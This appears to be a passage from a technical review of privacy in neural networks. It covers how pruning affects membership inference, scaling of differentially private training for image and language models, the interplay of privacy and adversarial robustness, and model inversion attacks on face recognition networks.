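| Data and network | Test accuracy, original | Test accuracy, pruned | Attack accuracy, original | Attack accuracy, pruned |
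|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 99.30 | 99.39 | 67.00 | 53.41 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 91.28 | 91.38 | 61.99 | 59.02 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 90.09 | 86.14 | 62.75 | 58.98 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 64.84 | 66.93 | 67.63 | 58.61 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 64.14 | 57.72 | 66.15 | 62.67 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 73.45 | 74.10 | 69.85 | 63.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.76 | 69.30 | 66.20 | 61.27 |

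The attack became less successful in every case, and only the MobileNets, which are already small, lost much accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the membership advantage fell from 39.7% to 27.0%.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the attacker was a trained neural network of an existing design that was not adapted to pruned targets. Song and Mittal had shown for other defences that simple thresholds can find leakage that such attackers miss.

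### What retraining does after pruning

Two years later, Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed the more usual order of work, which has three steps:

1. Train the full network.
2. Remove the least important weights, in this case between 50% and 90% of them.
3. Fine-tune the remaining weights on the same training pictures to recover the lost accuracy.

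The privacy problem starts in the third step, fine-tuning. Removing weights makes predictions worse for members and non-members alike. Fine-tuning repairs them for members directly, because it lowers the loss on those pictures. It helps non-members only to the extent that the repaired patterns carry over to new pictures. Members have also had a second round of training, so the network may end up more confident about them than it was before pruning.

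Yuan and Zhang removed 70% of the weights from a DenseNet121 and tested it on CIFAR-10. The gaps between members and non-members in confidence and sensitivity were both wider than in the original network. Sensitivity is how much a little random noise in the picture changes the network's outputs.

Pruning at these levels also leaves plenty of capacity. A ResNet-18 with 90% of its weights removed keeps about 1.1 million of its roughly 11 million. That is four times as many as a standard 20-layer network for CIFAR pictures has, and the 20-layer networks in the experiment by Lukasik and colleagues fitted 90% of the CIFAR-100 training set. The number of weights and the training time needed per memorised picture are not fixed either. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained convolutional networks on scrambled labels or pixels and found that the number of passes through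 the data a network needs to memorise every example can fall as the dataset grows.

Yuan and Zhang tested 255 pruned networks on seven datasets with four pruning methods. They also designed an attack that combines confidence, sensitivity and the correct label, which in effect lets it apply a different threshold to each class. At similar test accuracy, most pruned networks were easier to attack than the originals. Leakage was highest when pruning removed individual weights, or whole channels chosen by their scaling factors. It was lowest when pruning removed the filters with the smallest weights, and was sometimes lower than without pruning. Very heavy pruning could also reduce leakage, but it lowered accuracy too.

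The attacker doesn't need to know how the owner pruned the network. When Yuan and Zhang picked the pruning method and the share of removed weights at random for both the attacker and the owner, the attack lost less than 7% of its accuracy in ten of twelve combinations of dataset and network, and 27% in the worst one.

Their comparison is somewhat unfair, since the headline results use the new attack on pruned networks but a plain confidence threshold on the originals. They also ran each experiment only once. But the wider gaps in confidence and sensitivity don't depend on the choice of attack, and they appeared in most settings.

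The two studies can both be right, because Wang and colleagues pruned during training and chose the network that best withstood an attacker, while Yuan and Zhang pruned a finished network and then fine-tuned it without regard for privacy. When Yuan and Zhang added a penalty to the fine-tuning that makes the network's confidence profiles for different training pictures more similar, the accuracy of their attack fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. An attacker who knew about the penalty did better, but still worse than against an undefended pruned network. Leakage therefore seems to depend more on how the owner retrains the network than on how many weights remain.

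### The weights that carry the risk

Pruning would protect the training data if it removed the weights that reveal which examples the network was trained on. In *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability Are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights*, Fang and Kim (2026) tested whether it does.

The usual pruning score for a weight is the size of (weight × gradient), added up over batches of training pictures. A high score means changing the weight would change the loss a lot. To score privacy risk instead, Fang and Kim trained a copy of the trained network for 30 more steps, aiming to keep its loss on members low while moving its predictions on held-out non-members towards those of an untrained network. This exaggerates the difference between members and non-members, and Fang and Kim consider the weights with the highest scores during this process risky.

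Most weights scored low on both measures, and the few that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. The correlation was 0.83 over all the weights of a ResNet-18 and 0.94 in the convolutional layers. In a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of small patches, it was 0.77 overall. Part of this agreement is built in, because both scores multiply by the same weights and use the loss on members. Still, it explains what happened when Fang and Kim removed the 80% to 90% of a ResNet-18's weights that were least important for accuracy, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. Accuracy held up, but the difference in loss between members and new pictures did not shrink, because the removed weights had little to do with either.

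Removing the risky weights doesn't work either, because the network's accuracy collapses and fine-tuning can't restore it. Fang and Kim found that resetting them is enough. Their method returns the riskiest 1% to 10% of weights to their random starting values, freezes them, and trains the rest for 40 epochs with an existing privacy defence. They argue that this works because a weight's position in the network matters rather than its value. With 3% of the weights reset, the loss was 0.45 on training pictures and 0.80 on test pictures. Training from scratch with the same defence gave losses of 0.81 and 1.54, a gap about twice as large.

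### Average protection and individual protection

Fang and Kim also ran LiRA on their CIFAR-10 networks, so we can compare average leakage with leakage from the most exposed records. The AUC measures average leakage. It is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, and guessing gives 50%. RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling too low, and CCL changes the loss function.

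| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.44% | 85.00% | 2.18% |
| HAMP | 77.79% | 79.71% | 3.33% |
| HAMP, weights reset | 81.43% | 77.96% | 0.53% |
| RelaxLoss | 77.10% | 70.51% | 1.38% |
| RelaxLoss, weights reset | 76.86% | 68.31% | 0.03% |
| CCL | 79.56% | 83.95% | 1.50% |
| CCL, weights reset | 77.77% | 64.82% | 0.22% |

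HAMP lowered the AUC by five points, yet the attack found slightly more members with near certainty. The increase is within the variation between the three runs, but there is no sign of a decrease to match the AUC. Resetting weights under HAMP barely changed the AUC but cut the share of members found with near certainty to a sixth.

These rates are rough, because the attacker had only eight reference models, while Carlini and colleagues used 256 in their main experiments. They also depend on the attack. With RMIA, a newer attack, resetting weights under RelaxLoss raised the share of members found from 0.52% to 1.22%.

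Nobody has shown that pruning by itself protects the most exposed people. Wang and colleagues, and Yuan and Zhang, measured their attackers' average accuracy, and Fang and Kim tracked accuracy and loss for plain pruning. With the usual fine-tuning, pruning often fails to protect even the average record.

The evidence is better for networks that are small from the start. In the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, attacks identified fewer training members from smaller networks at low false positive rates. This fits the finding that the number of pictures with memorisation scores near 1 grows with network size. But the pictures a small network memorises aren't simply a subset of those a large one memorises. A small network mostly protects people whose records are ambiguous or mislabelled. Someone whose record is unusual but correct, like the photograph of the lion, may be better protected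 by a large one.

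## Wide networks trained with differential privacy

Changing a network's size gives some people in the training data more privacy and others less, and guarantees privacy to none of them. Training with differential privacy adds noise to give everyone the same guarantee, whatever the network's size. For years, many researchers expected that noise to badly hurt the performance of large networks.

### The private training step

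Most private training uses differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It limits how far any single picture can move the parameters, then hides the remaining influence under noise. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of about B pictures from the training set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each picture separately.
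3. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than a threshold C, scale it down to length C.
4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise from a bell curve to every entry.
5. Move the parameters against the result.
6. Add the cost of the step to the privacy budget spent so far, and stop when the budget runs out.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to

w ← w − η · [ (1/B) · Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σC/B) · ξ ],

where w stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate, gᵢ for the gradient of picture i and ξ for a list of independent standard bell-curve numbers. One picture can change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C. The noise in that sum has a spread of σC, so σ measures the noise against the largest influence one picture can have.

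The privacy budget used depends on σ, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps. For a fixed budget and batch size, more noise per step therefore allows more steps. The guarantee is slightly weaker than plain differential privacy because it allows a small extra probability of failure, typically 1 in 100,000 on CIFAR-10.

Batch normalisation doesn't fit differentially private training because it uses averages over the whole batch. These let one picture affect the gradients of all the others, so clipping no longer caps that picture's influence.

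### Why researchers expected large networks to fail

If we divide everything by C, the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1, however many parameters the network has. The noise has an independent entry for each of the p parameters, so its length is about

σ · √p / B.

Doubling a network's width multiplies the number of parameters, p, by four and so doubles the length of the noise. With σ = 3 and batches of 4,096 pictures, the noise has a length of about 1.2 for a WRN-16-4 (2.7 million parameters), 2.2 for a WRN-40-4 (8.9 million) and 4.4 for a WRN-28-10 (36 million). In all three, the noise is longer than the longest possible signal. Researchers therefore designed small networks for private training, or looked for ways to reduce the number of dimensions in the update.

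The noise does less harm than its length suggests, though. Its standard deviation along any fixed direction is σ/B, here 0.0007, regardless of the number of parameters. If only a few directions matter much for the loss, the noise in the others does little harm, while the signal accumulates over training steps.

### Private training on CIFAR-10

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, showed that standard wide residual networks can do well under private training. They started with a WRN-40-4 without batch normalisation and a privacy budget of 8, then added one change at a time. They measured accuracy on 5,000 images held out from the training set.

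| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting point, batches of 256 | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% |
| 16 distorted copies of each picture | 78.4% |
| Averaged weights | 79.7% |

Group normalisation rescales values within a single picture, so each picture's gradient stays independent of the others. Weight standardisation rescales the weights of each filter. De and colleagues averaged the gradients of all 16 distorted copies of a picture before clipping, so the picture's total influence was still at most C and the copies did not weaken the privacy guarantee. Averaging the weights over training does not weaken it either, because the guarantee already covers every intermediate version of the network.

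They then retrained on all 50,000 training pictures and measured accuracy on the official test set. For comparison, the table includes an earlier linear model by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, which used hand-designed image features.

| Privacy budget | Linear model | WRN-16-4 | WRN-40-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| 4 | – | 71.9% | 73.5% |
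| 6 | – | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| 8 | – | 79.5% | 81.4% |
| None | about 71% | over 94% | over 95% |

The previous best accuracy was 71.7% at a privacy budget of 7.5. The linear model was still the most accurate at the smallest budgets because it learns in few steps, but it has too little capacity to benefit much from a larger budget. The two residual networks have the same width, so comparing them tests the effect of depth.

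De and colleagues attributed the effect of depth to the speed of learning. They trained networks of 16 to 100 layers with the same noise until each had used a privacy budget of 64, which is too large to give meaningful privacy but shows how training unfolds. The deeper networks learned more slowly at first and overtook the shallower ones later. With 16 copies of each picture they learned faster, and the 40-layer network was clearly ahead of the 16-layer one by a budget of 8. A larger network can therefore do better if it learns fast enough to use its capacity before the budget runs out.

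De and colleagues came closest to comparing widths in their fine-tuning experiments. They first trained a WRN-40-4 and a WRN-28-10 without privacy on shrunken ImageNet images, then trained them privately on CIFAR-10. Despite having four times as many parameters, the WRN-28-10 was more accurate at every privacy budget, with 94.8% against 93.6% at a budget of 1 and 96.6% against 95.6% at 8. De and colleagues attribute this to better pretraining, since the WRN-28-10 had classified 62.4% of the ImageNet images correctly and the WRN-40-4 only 57.4%. The privacy guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images.

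*Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) tests a range of widths in small Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Without privacy, accuracy rose quickly up to a width of about 24 and then levelled off. With a privacy budget of 2, accuracy rose and then fell, and the best width on MNIST was only about 8. The noise added for privacy can therefore make networks less accurate beyond a certain width, although this may not hold for residual networks trained with large batches.

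De and colleagues also attacked their own training method to check that it leaked no more than theory allows. For each privacy budget, they trained a million small networks on MNIST, half of them with one extra blank image, and the attacker had to tell which networks had been trained on that image. The membership advantage was 0.06 at a budget of 1 and 0.31 at a budget of 8, within the theoretical limits of 0.46 and 1.00. With only 100 other training images, the advantage at a budget of 8 was 0.67. The blank image was the most conspicuous record they could find, so ordinary images should be harder to detect.

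### Private language models

De and colleagues used more computation for larger networks and batches. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, asked which size is best when the amount of computation is fixed. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. From these runs they predicted the loss for any combination of size, number of steps and σ/B.

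The cost of a run is proportional to

parameters × batch size × text length × steps,

so a larger model leaves less computation for large batches. Suppose that someone doubles a network's width and wants to keep the noise at the same length. The number of parameters goes up fourfold and the batch has to double, so each step costs eight times as much. The larger batch also spends the privacy budget faster, unless the dataset grows too.

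The best private model trained with 10²² arithmetic operations had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The best size was generally at least ten times smaller with privacy. McKenna and colleagues also compared three ways to use 10¹⁹ operations. The one closest to the usual scaling laws, a model of 335 million parameters trained with batches of 1,295 texts, did very badly at most privacy budgets.

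Extra computation also helps little beyond a certain point. With texts from 100 million people and a privacy budget of 1, the loss stopped improving much beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at a model size of 114 million parameters. Training a billion-parameter model efficiently is estimated to take data from about a billion people, 10²³ operations and a privacy budget of about 10.

Later that year, a Google team used an improved version of these laws to train a model of that size, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). It has a billion parameters and a privacy budget of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of its 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences. With σ = 0.614, the noise had a length of only about 0.04 on the scale used above, even with a billion parameters. So little noise was enough because each batch was a very small part of the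 dataset of 13 trillion tokens.

Its final loss was within 1% of the prediction, but private training still made the model much less capable. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 51.8%, against 71.3% for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and 51.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 and 6.0% for GPT-2. The team prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas all the non-private Gemma models sometimes did.

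The guarantee covers each sequence, not each person. If a document appears several times in the data, each copy counts as a separate record, so facts that occur in many sequences are less protected.

### Does private training make networks easier to fool?

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that networks trained with differential privacy could be easier to fool than ordinary ones, though some trained with very strong noise looked more robust. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, attributed this apparent robustness to a weak test.

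They trained two small convolutional networks on MNIST with different values of σ and C. Against some private versions of the first network, projected gradient descent stalled after about ten steps and never fooled the network on every picture. They then ran the boundary attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack on the first network. The boundary attack uses only predicted labels, without gradients. It starts from a picture that the network already mislabels and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The table gives its success rate when the total change is a straight-line distance of at most 1. The last column gives the distance that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to fool the network every time.

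| Training | σ | C | Boundary attack | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 19.1% | 1.20 |
| Private | 1.3 | 1 | 21.6% | 1.37 |
| Private | 3 | 1 | 26.0% | 1.24 |
| Private | 1.3 | 10 | 86.9% | 0.45 |
| Private | 2 | 10 | 98.3% | 0.29 |
| Private | 3 | 10 | 93.6% | 0.50 |

The networks in the last two rows, where projected gradient descent had stalled, were among the easiest to fool. Many of their gradients were exactly zero and others were enormous, so following them gave an attacker no useful direction. This is gradient masking, the same kind of failure that Croce and Hein found in many published defences. Boenisch and colleagues also found settings where the Carlini-Wagner attack gave misleading results. It needed distances of 1.34 to 1.82 on those networks, more than on the ordinary one, but the boundary attack fooled them on 81% to 95% of pictures.

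The boundary attack's success rate rose from 19% to 95% in these experiments, but this rate does not measure leakage. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) mistakenly cites the rise as a membership inference result.

The threshold C doesn't affect the privacy guarantee, so the two networks with σ = 3 are equally private, but the one with C = 1 is about as robust as the ordinary network and the one with C = 10 is nearly defenceless. A rough calculation suggests that the noise added with C = 10 made the weights large and random, and such weights make a network react strongly to small changes in its input. Boenisch and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 250, so with σ = 3 and C = 10 each step moved every weight by random noise with a spread of 0.006. Over 12,000 steps, that noise would add up to about 0.66 per weight if nothing counteracted it, compared with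 0.07 for C = 1. Weights in such networks usually start at around 0.1 or less.

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, also found that training settings affect robustness more than privacy itself does. They took a network that had learned image features from unlabelled ImageNet pictures and trained only its last layer privately on CIFAR-10. At a privacy budget of 2, raising the learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2 increased natural accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7% but reduced accuracy under attack at ε = 2/255 from 81.0% to 27.0%. Tuning a private network for natural accuracy alone may therefore leave it vulnerable to attack.

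They argued that clipping can even improve robustness. Their example has two classes of points, one more spread out than the other, and a linear classifier that learns only where to put the boundary. In ordinary training, badly misclassified points have large gradients, so the spread-out class moves the boundary towards the position with the best natural accuracy. With a very small clipping threshold C, every point has equal influence, and the boundary ends up where it better withstands attacks. The proof covers only classifiers whose single learned parameter is the boundary's position.

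### Training for privacy and robustness together

Adversarial training can be combined with DP-SGD. The program alters each picture with an attack before computing its gradient, and clipping then caps the picture's influence. The attack steps make an already slow method slower. If the program trains on extra altered copies of a picture, it must average their gradients before clipping, as De and colleagues did.

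*Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (Hayes, Balle and Kumar, 2022) studies the two goals together in logistic regression with d inputs. In its upper bound on the training loss, the noise added for privacy contributes terms proportional to d · σ², where σ is the noise scale, and the attack reduces the margin between the classes. These two effects add up with almost no interaction, but the gap between loss under attack and ordinary loss is wider with privacy and grows with d.

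They then trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a privacy budget of 3.8 and an attack limit of 0.3. Natural accuracy was 99.03% after ordinary training, 99.20% after adversarial training, 96.10% after private training and 94.43% after training that was both private and adversarial. Adversarial training improved robust accuracy somewhat less for private networks than for non-private ones, and this gap was larger on CIFAR-10 with a privacy budget of 8.

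Bu and Zhang report natural accuracy, robust accuracy and privacy budget for their pre-trained network on CIFAR-10. In the table, "tuned" means ordinary training with settings chosen for accuracy under attack. They chose the settings for both kinds of training at a limit of 2/255 and attacked with 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

| Privacy budget | Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
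|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned | 89.69% | 68.85% | 39.63% |
| 2 | Adversarial | 90.46% | 75.56% | 53.61% |
| 8 | Tuned | 91.22% | 71.08% | 39.28% |
| 8 | Adversarial | 91.70% | 78.62% | 57.84% |
| None | Tuned | 94.29% | 53.56% | 8.14% |
| None | Adversarial | 93.42% | 83.07% | 66.99% |

Without adversarial training, the private networks withstood attacks far better than the non-private one. With adversarial training, the non-private network did better, and a privacy budget of 2 lowered natural accuracy by 3 points and robust accuracy at 8/255 by 13 points. Bu and Zhang tried only gradient-based attacks, so their results didn't rule out the gradient masking that Boenisch and colleagues had found.

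These networks also avoid most of the problem of size, because private training changed only the last layer. Bu and Zhang trained all the layers of an 18-layer residual network to recognise smiling faces, without adversarial training. Robust accuracy at 2/255 was about 1% with or without privacy. They left open whether larger private networks are more robust.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) offers a theory of how width might matter. It analyzes convolutional networks with m filters for each of two classes, whose outputs are averages over the filters. Its upper bound on the loss under attack includes a privacy term proportional to m · σ and an attack term that mostly shrinks as 1/m, and the sum of two such terms is smallest at some intermediate width. But in this analysis wider networks also learn more slowly, and if the number of steps grows in proportion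 to m, the largest part of the attack term doesn't shrink.

Xu and Chen's experiments don't test this prediction, because they used a single width, m = 32, for the simulated data. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network trained with a privacy budget of 3 and no adversarial training reached 58% natural accuracy and 3% robust accuracy at 4/255. No published experiment seems to have both varied the width of a private network and measured its robustness.

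## Reconstructing training faces: leakage that follows robustness and not memorisation

Membership inference tests whether a network trained on a record the attacker already has, while model inversion tries to produce a picture of what a label stands for, using only the network and the label. If the network recognises faces, each label is a person, and a successful attack shows what that person looks like.

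In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Rasmus Torp, Shailen Smith and Adam Breuer argue that leakage through model inversion depends on how robust a network's features are, and that a network can memorise all its training pictures without letting an attacker reconstruct a face. They dispute what the designers of several defences assumed, that networks leak because they retain too much information about their training pictures.

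### How the attack works and how researchers score it

The attacker has white-box access, meaning all the network's parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. Early attacks adjusted the pixels of a picture directly, which works poorly on deep networks. Current attacks use a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face. The attacker searches for

minimise over z of L( T(G(z)), c ),

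where G is the generator, T the attacked network, c the label of the targeted person and L the usual loss. Torp and colleagues mainly used the Plug & Play Attack, which starts from randomly drawn faces, adjusts them for 50 steps and keeps the best results. Its generator had learned from photographs of other people, so it supplied general knowledge of faces and the attacked network had to supply the identity.

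They attacked networks that recognise 530 celebrities in the FaceScrub dataset or 1,000 people in CelebA. They scored each reconstruction with a separate network, Inception-v3, trained on the same people. The attack succeeds if Inception-v3's top prediction is the targeted person. *DiffMI* (2025) explains that a separate network is used because a reconstruction may exploit quirks of the attacked network without resembling anybody, so a match on another network is better evidence of a likeness.

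The separate network is easier to fool than this argument suggests. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, took reconstructions from a FaceScrub network and collected those that did not show the targeted person. Inception-v3 still accepted 89.04% of them, but it accepted 0.94% of photographs of strangers that were each paired with a random celebrity's name. The failed reconstructions seem to contain patterns that fool both networks, because both learned the same task from the same pictures. Success rates therefore overstate how many faces an attacker has recovered.

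Torp and colleagues also report the distance between the reconstruction and the nearest training picture of the targeted person. They calculate it from the lists of numbers that FaceNet, a face recognition network, produces for each face. A smaller distance means a closer likeness.

### Three tests of the memorisation account

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is a common measure of how strongly a network's internal outputs depend on its input pictures, and it is zero when the two are independent. A defence called BiDO adds HSIC to the training loss as a penalty. A 152-layer residual network (ResNet-152) trained with BiDO's recommended settings had an HSIC of about 73.7 at all four measured points, slightly above the 71.7 to 72.7 of an undefended network. TL-DMI, which trains only the later layers on the private faces, cut the attack's success from 88.2% to 19.0% but left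 HSIC roughly unchanged.

Torp and colleagues then retuned BiDO until HSIC actually fell, to between 1.3 and 9.3 at three of the four points, but the attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time. This result weakens the explanation that BiDO's designers gave, although HSIC is only one estimate of dependence and another might track leakage.

In the next test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the FaceScrub training pictures at random, so that a network could fit them only by memorising each one. ResNet-152 reached 99.6% accuracy on its training pictures and 0.1% on new ones. The reconstructions were much further from the training pictures than with correct labels, at a distance of 1.249 compared with 0.768.

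The result is less surprising than it sounds, because after shuffling each label covers pictures of many different people, so there is no common face for the attack to find. The same network would be almost defenceless against membership inference. An attacker who knows the shuffled labels and guesses "member" whenever the network predicts the shuffled label would flag 99.6% of members and hardly any non-members. Memorisation alone is clearly not enough for model inversion, but it can still reveal which pictures were used in training.

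For the last test, the researchers deleted over 97% of the pixels in every training picture. They placed a layer in front of the network that multiplies each pixel by a weight, and penalised the weights until most reached zero. Then they discarded that network and trained a new one only on the surviving pixels. This network, a ResNet-152, recognised 91.0% of new pictures, and the attack succeeded against it 59.2% of the time. The attack succeeded 63.4% of the time against an undefended network whose training was stopped early, at a similar accuracy of 91.7%.

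Some theoretical guarantees rule out recovering the deleted pixels, but they cover only unbiased methods, which use no outside knowledge. The generator supplies outside knowledge about what belongs between an eye and a mouth. The surviving pixels also carry more information than "under 3%" suggests. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and 2.2% of that is about 1,100, slightly more than a whole CIFAR-10 picture has. The procedure also chose which pixels to keep by training on the complete pictures. The experiment shows that deleting most of a face's pixels doesn't hide the person, though the network still had a good deal to learn from.

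### Small and large networks were about equally exposed

ResNet-152 has roughly five times as many parameters as ResNet-18, but the two were almost equally exposed on FaceScrub. With correct labels, the reconstruction distance was 0.781 for ResNet-18 and 0.768 for ResNet-152. In another run of the attack the order flipped (0.761 and 0.768), so the difference is probably noise. The attack succeeded 90.1% of the time against ResNet-18 and 88.2% against ResNet-152.

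On CelebA the small network leaked more than the large one (63.4% compared with 49.7%). The small networks on both CelebA and FaceScrub were also slightly more robust to tiny alterations. This fits the paper's account, but two pairs of networks are limited evidence. The pairs differ mainly in depth, and all the networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't test width. The results do contrast with memorisation scores, which change considerably with depth.

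### Robust and non-robust features

The proposed explanation builds on work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues from 2019. A feature is any quantity f(x) that a network can compute from a picture. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, because its sign then tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is robust if the average of

minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)

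is also positive, so that it still points to the right label after the worst allowed alteration. The shape of a jaw might be such a feature. A non-robust feature is useful on new pictures too, but an alteration that people can't see reverses it.

When a network identifies somebody by the jaw and eyes, an attacker has to draw those features correctly to raise its confidence, but when it relies on faint patterns in the pixels, the attacker can do so without drawing a likeness. If this explanation is right, defences against inversion work by making networks rely on such non-robust features, and those networks should be easy to fool.

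Torp and colleagues checked this with AutoAttack. Nearly every network scored zero at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, so they used much smaller limits. The table shows results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, in per cent. MID is a defence that limits the information passing through the network, and the last row shows a training method described below.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0025 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.00001 | Attack success |
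|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8 | 12.2 | 89.9 | 96.0 | 88.2 |
| BiDO | 92.8 | 12.1 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 78.0 |
| MID | 95.0 | 0.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 | 39.1 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 | 19.0 |
| Anti-adversarial | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 5.8 |

Even the largest of these limits is smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. "Robust" therefore means something much weaker here than in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where networks withstand changes of eight steps.

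The researchers fitted a formula to 18 networks, covering undefended training and these three defences:

log( leakage / (1 − leakage) ) = β₀ + β₁ · natural accuracy + β₂ · A(0.0025) + β₃ · A(0.0005) + β₄ · A(0.00001).

Leakage is the attack's success rate and A(ε) is robust accuracy at limit ε. The fit had a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 is a perfect fit, and its predictions were off by 4.2 points on average. A linear version fit almost as well (adjusted R² 0.934). Once the formula included robust accuracy, adding natural accuracy barely improved the fit. However, eighteen networks are few for fitting five coefficients, and the pseudo-R² fell to 0.837 when leakage was measured with another attack, IF-GMI.

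From the formula the researchers calculated a price for privacy. One point less leakage went with a loss of 0.31 points of robust accuracy at ε = 0.0025, 5.4 points at 0.0005 and 0.91 points at 0.00001. Each price is

1 / ( β · m · (1 − m) ),

where β is the coefficient for that limit and m the average leakage. A *small* coefficient therefore gives a high price. The 5.4 points reflect a weak link between leakage and robust accuracy at that limit, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 58.3. These are slopes of a fitted curve, and they don't tell an engineer what a given defence will cost.

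### Training a network to be fragile

To go beyond correlation, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. Their anti-adversarial training minimises

L(θ, x, y) + λ · [ minimum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y′) ],

where y′ is a randomly chosen wrong label. For each training picture, the program does the following:

1. Pick another person at random.
2. Alter the picture slightly, in three small gradient steps, so that the network leans towards that other person.
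3. Train the network to label the original picture correctly and the altered picture as the other person.

The network learns to give more weight to an invisible pattern than to the visible face, whereas ordinary adversarial training would keep the original label in step 3. The alteration was limited to only 0.00015.

The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub and randomly assigned half of them to this method. The attack succeeded 84% of the time against the ordinary networks and 6.5% against those using the method. In the main comparison, natural accuracy fell from 95.8% to 93.9%. The method protected ResNet-18 less well and reduced its accuracy more. Attack success fell from 90.1% to 11.0%, and natural accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.1%. This is the clearest benefit of size in these experiments. The larger network may have more room to learn both kinds of feature, but the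 researchers didn't test that explanation.

But the method makes the network extremely fragile. The anti-adversarial ResNet-152 had 11.9% robust accuracy when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.00001, about a four-hundredth of a brightness step. Smith and colleagues later described the method as a tool for showing cause and effect, not as a practical defence.

### Stronger attacks and a different judge

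The original formula left out defences that work by disrupting the attacker's gradients, because the researchers didn't expect the relation to hold for them. It also left out adversarially trained networks. When the same researchers later applied the published coefficients to 32 such networks, the pseudo-R² dropped to 0.317, and the networks leaked much less than predicted.

Smith and colleagues suspected that the attack had simply failed. They replaced its loss function and made its steps ten times larger, but kept the same generator and attacked networks. On FaceScrub this multiplied leakage by 1.16 to 6.59 for every method except anti-adversarial training, where it hardly changed. The worst case was NegLS, a defence that makes the network overconfident, which shrinks the attacker's gradients.

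They also adversarially trained a second version of Inception-v3 and used it to evaluate the same reconstructions. The table gives results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. "Strongest" means the highest success rate, or the smallest distance, across the standard attack and its two variants.

| Training | Standard attack, ordinary judge | Strongest attack, ordinary judge | Strongest attack, robust judge | Smallest FaceNet distance |
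|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 76.4% | 0.712 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 33.8% | 0.954 |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 47.6% | 0.796 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.01 | 67.6% | 84.2% | 97.0% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.031 | 43.0% | 63.2% | 96.0% | 0.829 |
| Anti-adversarial | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.225 |

With the stronger attacks and the robust judge, a formula refitted to 16 networks predicted leakage from the other 32 with a pseudo-R² of 0.740. The relation extends to defences that had looked like exceptions, but its typical error of 15.6 points makes it a rough guide. The coefficient for ε = 0.00001 was positive in the original formula but negative in every refit, so the 0.91-point increase in leakage originally estimated at that limit doesn't carry over.

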